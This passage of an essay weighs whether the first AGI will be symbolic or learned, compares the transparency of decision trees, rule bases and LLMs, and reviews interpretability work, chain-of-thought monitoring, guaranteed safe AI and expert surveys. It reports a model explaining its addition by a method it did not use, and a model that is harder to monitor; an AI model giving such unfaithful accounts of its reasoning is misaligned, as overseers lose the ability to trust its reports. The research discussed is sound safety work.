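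Filling a knowledge base is easier to imagine. In 2024 a group at TU Dresden got the small model GPT-4o mini to write out about 100 million simple facts. The earlier estimate for a hand-coded AGI was 200 million assertions, at a cost of $1.3 billion. Suppose an LLM uses 1,000 tokens to write and check each one, at $10 per million tokens:

200 million × 1,000 × $10 / 1 million = $2 million

So the expense that held Cyc back has almost disappeared, but errors are still a problem. If 1% of the assertions were false, two million would be false, and Cyc's problem with long chains of reasoning would return. The LLM would also have to state everything it knows explicitly, including how to recognise a writer's style. There seems to be little reason to rely on this copy for general work when the LLM itself is available, except where people need to inspect the knowledge or guarantee what the system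 will do.

### When the network can leave

For a mainly symbolic AGI to arise in this way, the finished program would have to work without the network that wrote it. Sorting programs and AlphaEvolve's multiplication method do. A program that understands speech, reads a contract and notices that a client is annoyed would need explicit code for tasks that explicit code has always done badly. Otherwise it would have to call a neural network for them, which would make it less symbolic the more it relied on the network.

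The search would also need a way to score its attempts. AlphaEvolve can score attempts by counting multiplications, but work that is hard to check is as much of a problem for program search as for reinforcement learning. The search would have to find programs far longer than those that solve ARC tasks, and the code it produces would have to adapt when the job changes. If an LLM has to rewrite the code every week, the LLM is still an essential part of the system.

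All of this could happen, especially if AI systems become much better researchers than people, but the chance that the first AGI runs mainly on explicit code is probably no higher than 2 or 3%.

Such a system would count as mainly learned under the working definition, like the expert system whose rules an LLM wrote. It wouldn't count as modern machine learning, though, because deep networks would no longer hold most of its knowledge. Ndea's design would also be mainly learned if it found its own routines in data, but it could be a hybrid if people had to write much of the library. A forecaster who gives Chollet's approach 5% should therefore add most of that to machine learning and hardly any to hand-coding. But if the question is whether the first AGI will be "based on deep learning", the same 5% might belong under "no".

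## Whether the system will be understandable

Code is easier to read than weights, so some people who worry about AI have hoped for a symbolic AGI. Whether a readable system would help depends on what someone needs to know about it. An engineer repairing the system, a customer whose loan it has refused and a regulator deciding whether to license it need to know different things. Weller (2017), in *Transparency*, points out that transparency is hard to measure objectively and that its benefits vary with the context.

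### Four senses of transparency

"Transparent" can mean at least four things about an AI system:

- Readable parts: someone who looks at one part can say what it does.
- Predictable behaviour: someone can say in advance what the system will do with a new input.
- Explainable decisions: after a decision, someone can find out what led to it and what would have changed it.
- Provable properties: a mathematical proof shows that something holds for every possible input, including inputs that nobody has tested.

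Understanding how a system works is different from being able to predict what it will do. Deep Blue's programmers could read its code but couldn't predict its moves. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that this was unavoidable, because a program that played only the moves its programmers would have chosen could not have beaten Kasparov. The programmers could predict only that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions. Conversely, people predict their colleagues' behavior fairly well without knowing what any of their neurons do.

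Bostrom and Yudkowsky think predictability matters most to the people a system governs. They compare it to the rule that judges follow precedent. Following precedent lets people sign contracts knowing how a court will read them, though an engineer might find it odd to keep using old answers when better ones are available.

### A tree, a rule base, a codebase and an LLM

Suppose a bank uses a small decision tree to approve or refuse mortgages. The tree checks whether the repayments would exceed 40% of the applicant's income, whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past two years, and whether the deposit is below 10%. Three yes-or-no checks give at most eight combinations. A clerk can predict every decision and explain it by following one branch. The clerk can also go through all the combinations and prove that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal.

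In an expert system with 10,000 rules, each rule is still a readable sentence, and the program can list the rules behind any conclusion. Predicting its behaviour is much harder because the rules interact. The number of pairs is

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = about 50 million

At a minute per pair, one person would need over 400 years of full-time work to check every pair of rules. The rules in most pairs are unrelated, and software can pick out the pairs that mention the same facts, but large rule bases were still hard to manage in practice. By 1987 XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computer orders, had 6,200 rules. About half of them changed every year, and its engineers reported that changing the system was getting harder.

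Large, old codebases have similar problems. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put new software on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained a routine that nobody had used for years, and the new settings switched it on. The firm lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. Engineers could explain the failure afterwards, but they hadn't predicted it.

Proofs about code are possible but take a lot of work. In 2009 researchers in Australia finished proving that seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, meets its specification. The proof took about 20 person-years, including the work on tools. At that rate, a proof for the half-million lines of Claude Code's harness would take about 1,150 person-years.

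An LLM does worst on three of the four counts. A single weight means nothing by itself, and nobody can prove much about the content of the model's answers. Regular users can often guess roughly what it will reply, but new abilities still surprise its developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved suddenly once people prompted them to work step by step. The report also says that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

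| System | Readable parts | Predictable behaviour | Explainable decisions | Provable properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert system with 10,000 rules | One rule at a time | In familiar cases | Usually | Some |
| Large old codebase | Mostly, line by line | In familiar cases | Usually, after some debugging | For small critical parts |
| LLM | Very few, with special tools | Roughly, from experience | Partly | Almost none about its answers |

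### The argument that the route decides

Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose algorithm never receives an applicant's race but approves fewer and fewer black applicants. Finding out why may be nearly impossible if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, but an auditor examining a decision tree may discover that it uses the addresses of people who have lived in poor areas.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, described a more general version of this view in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013). Logic-based systems are typically more transparent than statistical ones, he wrote, and many of the most capable methods are among the least transparent. He thought reliability should come before capability in an AGI, so the common view suggested investing disproportionately in transparent methods. A full argument from the route to transparency needs four premises:

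1. Hand-coded parts are readable.
2. They stay readable at the scale of an AGI.
3. Learned parts stay opaque.
4. A hybrid is as opaque as its most opaque necessary part.

If all four are true, only a mainly hand-coded AGI would be understandable. But the mortgage example doesn't quite support that conclusion, because both of the bank's algorithms are learned. A program that learns decision trees picks the checks from data. The example shows that the form of the finished system matters, and a learned system can have a readable form. An expert system with rules written by an LLM would have one.

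Understandable systems aren't always less capable, either. In 2017 Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues found that three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula. But nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for recognising a cat, and much of what an AGI would need to do is more like recognising cats than predicting reoffending.

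An old objection to the claim that hand-coded parts are readable comes from Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that AI researchers gave their routines names like "UNDERSTAND" and then believed the names. He suggested calling the routine "G0034" and seeing whether anybody was still impressed. Much of the apparent meaning of a rule such as "people love their children" comes from the English words, which the program doesn't use. A defender of Cyc could reply that "love" also occurs in many other rules, which together fix a good part of its meaning for the program. The defender has the better case here, since a person can at least dispute a written rule but can't dispute a weight of 0.0173. Muehlhauser's essay quotes a qualification from a 1988 work by Galliers, that logical axioms are open to examination, but the important properties of ordinary computer code often belong to the program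 as a whole, and nobody can point to the part responsible.

Scale is a more serious problem, and Muehlhauser raised it himself. He thought a logical system of 200 rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network (a diagram of facts joined by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but he wasn't sure this would still be true with 100,000 of each. People can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a given fact. A hand-coded AGI would need 200 million assertions, according to the guess in an earlier section. Reading them once, at ten seconds each, would take one person about 280 working years.

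Nobody would have to read them all to explain one decision. Cyc's longer arguments had about a hundred steps, which a person could read in 17 minutes. So a hand-coded AGI might be able to account for its decisions even if nobody could understand all of it or predict its behavior, and that would be an advantage over an LLM. Muehlhauser also wondered how much of any system's transparency comes from the tools people use to inspect it, and neural networks have gained many new tools since he wrote.

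### Looking inside a neural network

Neural networks are hard to read partly because they store many more concepts than they have neurons. Each concept corresponds to a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the directions overlap slightly. If a layer has 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two randomly chosen directions is typically about

1 / √10,000 = 0.01

where 0 means perpendicular. There is room for vastly more than 10,000 directions that barely interfere with one another, but any single neuron then takes part in many unrelated concepts. Researchers call this superposition.

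In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which works around superposition for one output token at a time. Its researchers trained a second network to imitate part of the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, using about 30 million "features". Only a few of these are active at once, and people can often tell what a feature responds to, such as Texas. The researchers then worked backwards from the output, calculated how much each active feature had contributed to the next, and dropped the weak links.

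Researchers diagrammed how a language model completed the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The diagram led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When they replaced the model's Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento", which showed that the diagram captured at least part of how the model reached its answer.

In another case, the model had to add 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When someone asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the standard method of adding the digits and carrying the one, which the model had not used.

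The method gave Anthropic's researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a short prompt took hours of work. Since each diagram explains one token, explaining a 500-token answer would take 1,000 hours at two hours a token. The second network is also only an approximation of the model, and the diagrams don't explain why the attention mechanism attended to the tokens it did.

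Features may not always be the right units, either. In October 2025 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line in fixed-width text, which requires tracking how many characters the line already contains. The model stored this count as a position along a curve and compared that position with the line width to calculate whether the next word would fit. Several features were each active over a certain range of lengths, so a diagram of separate features was accurate but much more complicated than necessary.

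OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler. In November 2025 its researchers trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to be zero. In the most extreme case, about 999 in every 1,000 were zero. They then removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance on a chosen task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same loss.

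One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A person can follow the whole circuit. Early neurons detect the opening mark and whether it is single or double, attention copies that information to the end of the string, and the model outputs the matching mark. However, these networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. At that ratio, a training run that would have cost $100 million would cost at least $10 billion. OpenAI's result therefore shows that learned parts can be readable, but not that anyone could afford to build an AGI from them.

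In *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, Xiaocong Yang (2026) objects to explaining a network after training it, because the tools add errors of their own and developers usually leave them out of the finished product, as they are too large to run alongside it. Yang cites a 2026 paper by Basu and colleagues, who found that a model could give wrong answers even when its internal representations were nearly perfect, and that adjusting the representations didn't reliably correct the answers. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to control a model, though it matters less to an auditor who only wants to know what went wrong.

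AI systems may eventually do most of this work, so it would no longer be limited by human hours. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for all 307,200 neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. About 1,000 of the explanations, or roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Current models would surely do better, but many neurons have no short explanation because of superposition.

Researchers can already explain some small circuits and some individual answers, so the premise that learned parts stay opaque is too strong. But most of what a leading model does is still opaque in practice, and the models have also been improving quickly.

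### Reading the chain of thought

A reasoning model also writes its chain of thought in ordinary language, which people can read without special tools. In July 2025 more than forty researchers, from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, published a paper calling this a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. A person or another AI system can read the reasoning and look for signs that the model intends to do something harmful.

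The researchers did not claim that a chain of thought is a complete record of what the network computes. They called the opportunity fragile because nothing guarantees that models built or trained in other ways will be equally easy to monitor. They asked developers to measure how monitorable each model is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train the next one.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors. The statement is credible because a company has little to gain from announcing this about its flagship, though one model doesn't establish a trend. Astra was built in much the same way as its predecessors, so how understandable a system is must depend on the choices developers make within machine learning, as well as on the choice between machine learning and hand-coding.

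### What researchers expected by 2028

In October 2023 the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 912 of them answered a question about whether, with typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028, it would be "possible for users to know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice". The system would have to explain its internal decision-making correctly and in a way people could understand, even if the decision was wrong.

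Only 20% of respondents to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gave this better than even odds, and the median answer was "unlikely", meaning a probability of 10% to 40%. The survey's breakdown of answers adds up to only 80%, so it must contain a misprint. The missing 20% almost certainly belongs in one of the two lowest categories, since otherwise the median would not be "unlikely". That would put about 60% of respondents below a 40% probability.

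A similar question about 2043 got a median answer of "even chance". But that question was about whether at least *some* leading systems could be trusted to explain their actions accurately, which is more likely than typical systems doing so. The difference between the answers therefore doesn't show how much progress the respondents expected in fifteen years.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, gives no new figure for the question about true reasons. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the new survey, gives a response rate of 10% and notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. Those researchers are the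 most likely to have used the newest interpretability tools.

The pessimists of 2023 look right so far, and there is little time for that to change by 2028. A user can ask a model why it did something, but the reply may describe a different method from the one it used, as in the example of adding 36 and 59. Circuit tracing is a tool for researchers and takes hours.

### What a symbolic part adds

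The remaining premise is that a hybrid is as opaque as its most opaque necessary part. Yang's example of a hybrid is a customer-service agent that handles a refund. Suppose a neural network reads the customer's email and outputs three symbols: the item was damaged, the customer bought it 12 days ago, and it cost $80. A hand-written program then applies the rule that damaged items bought less than 30 days ago get a full refund.

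The program can show exactly why those three symbols led to a refund of $80. Marra and colleagues say that this kind of explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't explain how the network produced its symbols. The explanation would be the same whether the network output "damaged" because the photograph showed a crack or because angry customers in its training data usually had damaged goods.

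It is still useful, because a member of staff who can see that the toaster is fine can change "damaged" to "undamaged", and the program will work out the right refund. Marra and colleagues add that such corrections can serve as training data, so the network doesn't repeat the mistake. They consider a hybrid interpretable by design only if the symbolic reasoning is short enough to follow and the symbols mean the same to the network as they do to people. The example of pedestrians labelled as red lights shows that the second condition may not hold.

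The premise is therefore roughly right about explanations, although a hybrid at least narrows down what remains unexplained. It is wrong about proofs, because a final program could block any refund larger than the price, like the warehouse robot's shield. A proof about that program would hold however the network arrived at the amount, as long as the price was correct and nobody could pay a refund any other way.

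Yang wants to build this kind of structure into LLMs themselves. In the proposed design, the calculation behind each output passes through several checkpoints. People must be able to read the value at each checkpoint without special tools, and the rest of the calculation must use that value, so changing it changes the result. An auditor could pause the system at "refund amount: $800", correct the amount to $80 and let the system continue.

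Yang rejects both the weaker versions, which check only the finished output or a single checkpoint, and the stronger version, which makes every part readable. Checking the output is too late to prevent some harms and doesn't show where an error arose, while a single checkpoint covers only one stage of a long calculation. Making every part readable would require giving up superposition, so the network could store far fewer concepts.

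The paper is a proposal with no experiments, and Yang acknowledges several obstacles. A general system would need a set of readable concepts as broad as an LLM's knowledge, which Cyc failed to build by hand. Yang suggests building one by automatically merging existing symbolic systems. Most existing hybrids also follow a fixed sequence of steps for one kind of task. Nobody knows exactly which knowledge should be symbolic, because some of it is a matter of degree, such as whether two words are near-synonyms, and some is strictly right or wrong, such as whether a line of code has all its brackets.

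Even if the design worked, the checkpoints might miss the most important reasoning. "Refund amount" is easy to define, but a legal assistant would need a checkpoint for something like "strength of the other side's argument". A lawyer could read a value of 0.7 there without knowing whether the network had understood the argument.

### Choosing a route for its proofs

Some researchers want to rely on proofs instead of understanding. In 2023 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that mathematical proof was the only path to controllable AGI. They proposed letting neural networks learn, then having AI systems turn what the networks had learned into ordinary code, with a proof that the code met a specification. People would need to trust only the specification and a small proof checker, and wouldn't need to understand the code or even the proof.

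Tegmark's group tried the conversion step in 2024 on small recurrent networks. Their program extracted the algorithm a network had learned and rewrote it in Python. It succeeded on 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 couldn't solve by writing a program directly. The tasks were short and exact, like programming exercises. Nothing similar exists for a model that reads contracts, and such a model might not contain an algorithm short enough to extract.

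A broader proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", followed in May 2024 from a group that included David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Tegmark and Omohundro. It has three components:

1. A world model describes how the AI's actions would affect the world.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier checks that the AI's plan or program meets the specification if the world model is right.

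The guarantee can be a probability. The AI itself can be a black box, so the approach is compatible with any way of building it. But the approach does need an explicit world model and specification around the AI. The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas, with Dalrymple in charge.

The usual objection is that proofs are about models, and harm happens in the world. If a verifier proves that a plan has at most a one in a million chance of causing harm according to the world model, then

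chance of harm ≤ 1 in 1,000,000 + chance that the world model is wrong

If there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, the total chance of failure is still about 1%, and a stronger proof hardly reduces it. Muehlhauser's essay quotes John Fox making a similar point in 1993. A guarantee depends on the designer's ability to foresee hazards, and nobody can completely monitor the surroundings in which a real system operates.

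Writing the specification may be even harder. Engineers can list what a toaster should do, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that there may be no such list for an AGI, which has to act in situations that nobody has foreseen. They conclude that people would have to verify what the system is trying to do, which for a learned AGI would depend on interpretability.

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI can reply that they could start with narrow systems rather than the whole world. Engineers already have good models of electricity grids and computer chips, and a proof that a plan can't overload a power line would be valuable even if it covered nothing else. Critical software is another good candidate, but Muehlhauser's essay quotes Bowen and Hinchey, who noted in 1995 that engineers had applied formal methods to only about a tenth of even CICS, a celebrated example of their use. Cost was one of the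 main reasons.

The work needed to verify software is now falling quickly. In September 2025 a group including Tegmark reported that the best LLM result on a standard test of verifying programs in Dafny, a language designed for proofs, had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. When LLMs had to write both the program and its proof from a formal specification, they succeeded 82% of the time in Dafny but only 27% in Lean. Most of the tasks were short exercises, but if the trend continues, verifying half a million lines might take far less than the 1,150 person-years that the seL4 rate implies. Tegmark and Omohundro's idea therefore looks more practical than it did in 2023, at least for software with a clear specification.

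This progress comes from LLMs, so machine learning may be the cheapest way to get verified code. A learned AGI could run inside software that provably prevents it from opening certain files or spending more than a set amount. But nobody knows how to formally specify good legal advice, and a proof about the surrounding software would not show whether the advice was sound.

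## What experts and forecasters expect

Experts' and forecasters' predictions about how AGI will be built seem to conflict. About three-quarters of the researchers in a 2025 survey doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. But in 2024 the typical forecaster on Metaculus, a website where volunteers put probabilities on future events, gave a 95% chance that the first AGI would be based on deep learning.

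### A poll from the time of AlexNet

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a poll they ran between November 2012 and May 2013. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". People could tick as many of the seventeen options as they liked. These are some of the results:

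| Approach | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms that neuroscientists find in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

Neural networks came fourth, only months after AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest. Logic-based systems, the option closest to hand-coding, got about half as many ticks.

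Of the 549 people invited, 170 answered, and they weren't typical AI researchers. 72 had attended conferences on AGI in Oxford, 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and only 29 came from a list of the hundred most cited AI researchers. The groups gave similar answers, except that 46% of the AGI group ticked copying a whole brain in software and none of the most cited researchers did.

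The average respondent ticked nearly five options, so someone who ticked neural networks didn't necessarily expect them to contribute the most. Today's approach combines neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets. If respondents chose those three independently, about 5% would have ticked them all (0.396 × 0.373 × 0.355). The true share was probably higher, since people who ticked one may well have been more likely to tick the others.

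Some people also answered carelessly. About 30 ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven chose "never" for the date by which such a machine would have a 50% chance of existing. Müller and Bostrom wrote that the particular options were "not of much significance". They included the question partly to make people think about what the machine would need before guessing a date. The poll is a good record of how open the question looked in 2012, but the 39.6% figure is not a forecast for neural networks.

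### Language researchers in 2022

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked more precise questions in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey they ran in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. NLP (natural language processing) is the study of how computers handle human language. Respondents had to agree or disagree with a series of statements, with no neutral option.

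A large majority of respondents disagreed that, with the computation and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve "any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Respondents split almost exactly in half on whether explicit representations of language structure, based on linguistic theory, would be necessary for *some* important problems, and on whether NLP would need strong assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems.

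The words "any" and "some" matter a lot here, because someone who thought explicit grammar was necessary for a single important application, such as translating legal contracts, would reject the statement about scaling and accept the one about structure. An AGI doesn't have to solve every important language processing problem, so the result is weaker evidence against scaling to AGI than it seems.

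More researchers rejected the idea that scaling would be enough than thought linguistic structure necessary, so many of them must have thought something else was needed. The largest group expected the most influential advances of the next ten years to come from better ways of defining problems and tasks. A narrow majority considered recent large-scale models significant steps towards AGI. Many researchers therefore saw large neural networks as progress towards AGI but didn't think making them larger would be enough.

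Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how the others would answer. Respondents greatly overestimated their peers' faith in scaling and underestimated their support for linguistic structure. If specialists can be so wrong about their own field, outsiders who rely on conferences or social media probably have an even less accurate impression of what most researchers think.

The results cover 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans were overrepresented and Asian researchers underrepresented, and 73% of respondents worked in universities.

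### The AAAI survey of 2025

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a large society of AI researchers, surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students.

The best-known result is that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Journalists have reported this as several different findings. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrows "current AI approaches" to language models. The *Nature* article that Scientific American reprinted says the question was whether neural networks alone will be enough, and that the vast majority answered no. LeCun, for example, would answer no about current approaches but yes about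 neural networks, because his own approach, JEPA, is a neural network.

Even the original wording can be read in different ways. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) distinguishes evolutions of the current paradigm, which a large community is already working on with leading models, from paradigm shifts, such as new architectures or new ways of optimizing them. It predicts that AGI will need some of the evolutions, and says the shifts are nearly impossible to predict. A researcher might think that AGI will be an LLM that also learns continually. She might answer "likely" if she considers this an evolution of current approaches, but she would answer "unlikely" if she thinks "scaling up" means only adding chips and data.

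The survey also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8% said at least half, including 24.8% who said three-quarters or more. The other 38.2% said a quarter or less. Slightly over 55% of respondents chose to answer the questions on reasoning, so the number of people who said at least half was about

475 × 0.55 × 0.618 = 161

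That is about a third of everyone who took the survey.

A bigger problem is that a "percentage of techniques" has no unit. Claude Code, for example, is almost entirely symbolic when measured by lines of source code, but almost entirely learned when measured by storage. Respondents could also have counted reasoning steps or research ideas, so two people who expected the same AGI could have answered 10% and 90%.

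Many respondents seem to have had a loose idea of symbolic techniques, since only 23.7% said that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning. If the same people answered both questions, at least 38% (61.8 − 23.7) wanted half or more of the techniques to be symbolic but didn't think reasoning required a formal solver. 76.9% also rated combining learning and reasoning as very important, so the survey is good evidence that researchers want symbolic methods to play some part, though not that the first AGI will need a hand-written symbolic reasoner.

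No comparable survey of AI researchers in 2026 seems to have asked how AGI will be built. The nearest is a poll of 350 foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that 46% expect the ability to develop frontier AI to stay with a few actors until 2035, while 54% expect it to spread to dozens. They suggest that the first group expects scaling to keep working, which would keep development expensive, and that the second expects breakthroughs to make it cheaper. Their guess is plausible, but Chinese companies could also spread the technology by copying American models, without any breakthrough. The poll also found that 64% think poorer countries will benefit much only if developers move to less resource-intensive AI, which doesn't mean they expect developers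 to do so.

### Forecasts about deep learning

Barnett asked forecasters on Metaculus, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* In October 2024, the median forecast from 267 people was a 95% probability that it will be, and the mean was 84.8%.

The mean is lower because some people strongly disagree. If everyone had answered either 95% or 10%, for example, about 12% of them would have to be at 10%:

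0.88 × 95% + 0.12 × 10% = 84.8%

So a group of around thirty doubters would be enough to explain the gap.

A month later the question still had 267 forecasters and a median of 95%, and the mean on Barnett's page was 85.1%. One person changing an answer from 15% to 95% could have caused the whole difference in the mean. Both readings are about two years old, and AI has changed a great deal since then, so they may not show what forecasters think now.

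The question also covers some hybrids. Most people would say AlphaProof is based on deep learning, although it is a hybrid under the working definition. A forecaster who expected the first AGI to resemble a much broader version of AlphaProof could therefore reasonably answer 95%. The forecast implies that a hand-coded AGI is very unlikely, but it doesn't distinguish mainly learned systems from hybrids.

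An earlier poll, from November 2020 on an online forum about AI and rationality, divided the question more usefully. Respondents gave probabilities for three possibilities: AGI would come from deep learning with small variations, such as a larger GPT model with reinforcement learning; it would need one to three more insights as important as deep learning; or it would need more than three. One reader was surprised by how many people expected to need more insights of that size. Another asked what would count as one, and suggested a successor to backpropagation, the procedure that computes the slopes in gradient descent. This reader thought that finding a way to stop small changes to an image from fooling a network would be a major advance but not a big enough one. People who expected the same future would have given different probabilities if they disagreed about which advances were big enough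 to count.

### How 76% and 95% can both be right

The AAAI figure of 76% is the share of researchers who called it unlikely that scaling is enough, while the Metaculus figure is a typical forecaster's probability. All 475 researchers could have called it unlikely while giving it a 30% chance, so the 76% doesn't mean that researchers give scaling a 24% chance.

The two questions also concern different claims. The table gives the probabilities of an imaginary expert:

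| How the first AGI is built | Probability | Is scaling enough? | Is it based on deep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, scaled up | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| New methods of deep learning | 55% | No | Yes |
| Deep networks with a hand-designed symbolic reasoner | 20% | No | Yes |
| Anything else | 5% | No | No |

This expert gives scaling a 20% chance, so she would tell AAAI that it is unlikely to succeed. She would also answer 95% on Metaculus. The two answers are consistent because the 95% also includes her 55% for new deep learning methods and 20% for hybrids.

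The two groups probably also disagree somewhat. AAAI's respondents were mostly academics, while anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and people who choose to answer a question about AGI there may be unusually interested in deep learning. Metaculus scores its users' forecasts, which gives them a reason to be accurate that survey respondents lack. But that incentive is weak for this question because nobody can be scored until somebody builds an AGI.

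### The argument at Davos

The heads of the AI companies also disagree about the route. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) describes what several of them said around the World Economic Forum in January 2026.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said today's systems were "nowhere near" AGI. He gave a 50% chance of reaching it within the decade, though not with models built exactly like current ones. He thought it might take "one or two more breakthroughs", and wanted systems to learn from a few examples, keep learning, remember things for longer, and reason and plan better.

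LeCun said that LLMs would never reach human-level intelligence, and said of Silicon Valley, "They're all digging the same trench." Amodei predicted that AI would do all the work of software developers within a year and Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. Altman has said that AI is already starting to move past AGI towards superintelligence.

Kahn groups Hassabis with LeCun as experts who say LLMs aren't the path to human-level intelligence. But Hassabis seems closer to Amodei on how to reach it. Hassabis wants to make one or two additions to the current approach, and his company keeps building larger Gemini models, whereas LeCun wants to replace the approach. Hassabis also has an unusually demanding definition of AGI, which requires every cognitive ability that people have, including the creativity of the greatest scientists and artists. Many researchers would call a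 system AGI if it could do nearly all ordinary office work, but he would not.

Some of these positions have since moved closer together. Altman's bet that a new architecture will bring a gain as large as the one from transformers is close to Hassabis's expectation of another breakthrough. LeCun hasn't changed his mind about LLMs. Amodei's prediction about software developers has a deadline of January 2027 and looks very likely to fail. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but in October 2026 OpenAI's agents still failed more than half the time on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks.

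Despite their disagreements, Hassabis, LeCun, Amodei and Altman all run companies that are trying to build advanced AI by training neural networks rather than by hand-coding it.

### Self-selection

People who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it. In the AAAI survey, 79% of those who answered the questions on reasoning said the topic was relevant to their research. Only 36% of respondents answered the questions for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, which warns readers about this bias.

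A rough calculation gives an idea of how much it could matter. Suppose people who thought reasoning needed at least half symbolic techniques were twice as likely to answer as people who didn't. Halving their weight gives

30.9 / (30.9 + 38.2) = 45%

so the majority for symbolic techniques would disappear. The same correction to the 76% who doubted scaling gives 38 / (38 + 24), or 61%, which is still a clear majority. The doubts about scaling are therefore the more robust of the two results.

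The wording of some questions may also have encouraged scepticism. *AI Perception vs. Reality* asked how the mismatch between perception and reality was hindering AI research, which assumes that it was. Of those who answered that chapter's questions, 74% said hype was driving the direction of research. Respondents weren't hostile to the goal of building AGI, since 70% opposed pausing AGI research until full safety mechanisms were in place, according to TechSpot.

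### Professional stakes

Amodei and Altman sell LLMs, so they benefit greatly when investors believe in scaling. But LeCun has raised over a billion dollars for an alternative, and Sutton and Chollet have also founded companies to pursue their own methods. According to Scientific American, IBM is backing neurosymbolic techniques as a path to AGI. Academics have an interest too, because most can't afford to train a leading model and their work would matter more if scaling stalled. Several members of the AAAI panel have spent much of their careers on symbolic reasoning.

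These interests don't prove that anyone is insincere. LeCun said at Davos that Meta's exclusive focus on LLMs was part of why he left, so his opinion partly explains his present job rather than the other way round. Still, it makes sense to give more weight to people who speak against their interests. Hassabis and Altman both run companies that depend on LLMs, so their expectation of further breakthroughs is better evidence that scaling alone won't be enough than the same opinion from a rival.

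Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, told *Nature* that arguing over whether neural or symbolic methods are right is a distraction. "I'm a magpie," she said. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better." She also thought that trying to turn common sense into mathematics, as Cyc did, was almost surely a bad idea. Researchers like her, who are willing to use either method, may be the best to survey, but they are less likely to give a journalist a strong opinion.

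### The experts' track record

Experts have tended to underestimate recent progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a regular panel of AI experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In a forecasting tournament the institute held in 2022, AI experts gave about a 9% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records on other kinds of question, gave about 2%. Two language models reached that standard in July 2025.

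Those forecasts were about the speed of progress, but they bear indirectly on the route to AGI. If experts keep underestimating what current methods can do, some of the 76% who doubt scaling may be making the same mistake. This is a reason to discount their doubts only a little, because mathematics is unusually easy to check, and optimistic forecasts such as *AI 2027* have overestimated AI's progress on real work.

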